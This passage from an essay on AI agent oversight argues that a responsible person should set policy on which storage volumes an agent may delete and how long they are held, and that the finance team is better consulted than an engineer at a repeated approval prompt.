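Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person doesn't have to approve every action. The company could instead make someone responsible for deciding which volumes the agent may delete and how long to hold them. That person could take a week to decide and consult other teams, which an engineer facing an approval prompt usually can't do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that a reviewer should not benefit from approval, which would rule out the engineer who needs disk space today.

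The argument from local knowledge depends on asking the right person. In the storage example, the finance team probably knew about the monthly billing run, but nobody showed them the request. Sending them a list of the volumes in the holding area would use that knowledge better than asking the storage engineer to confirm the deletion twice.
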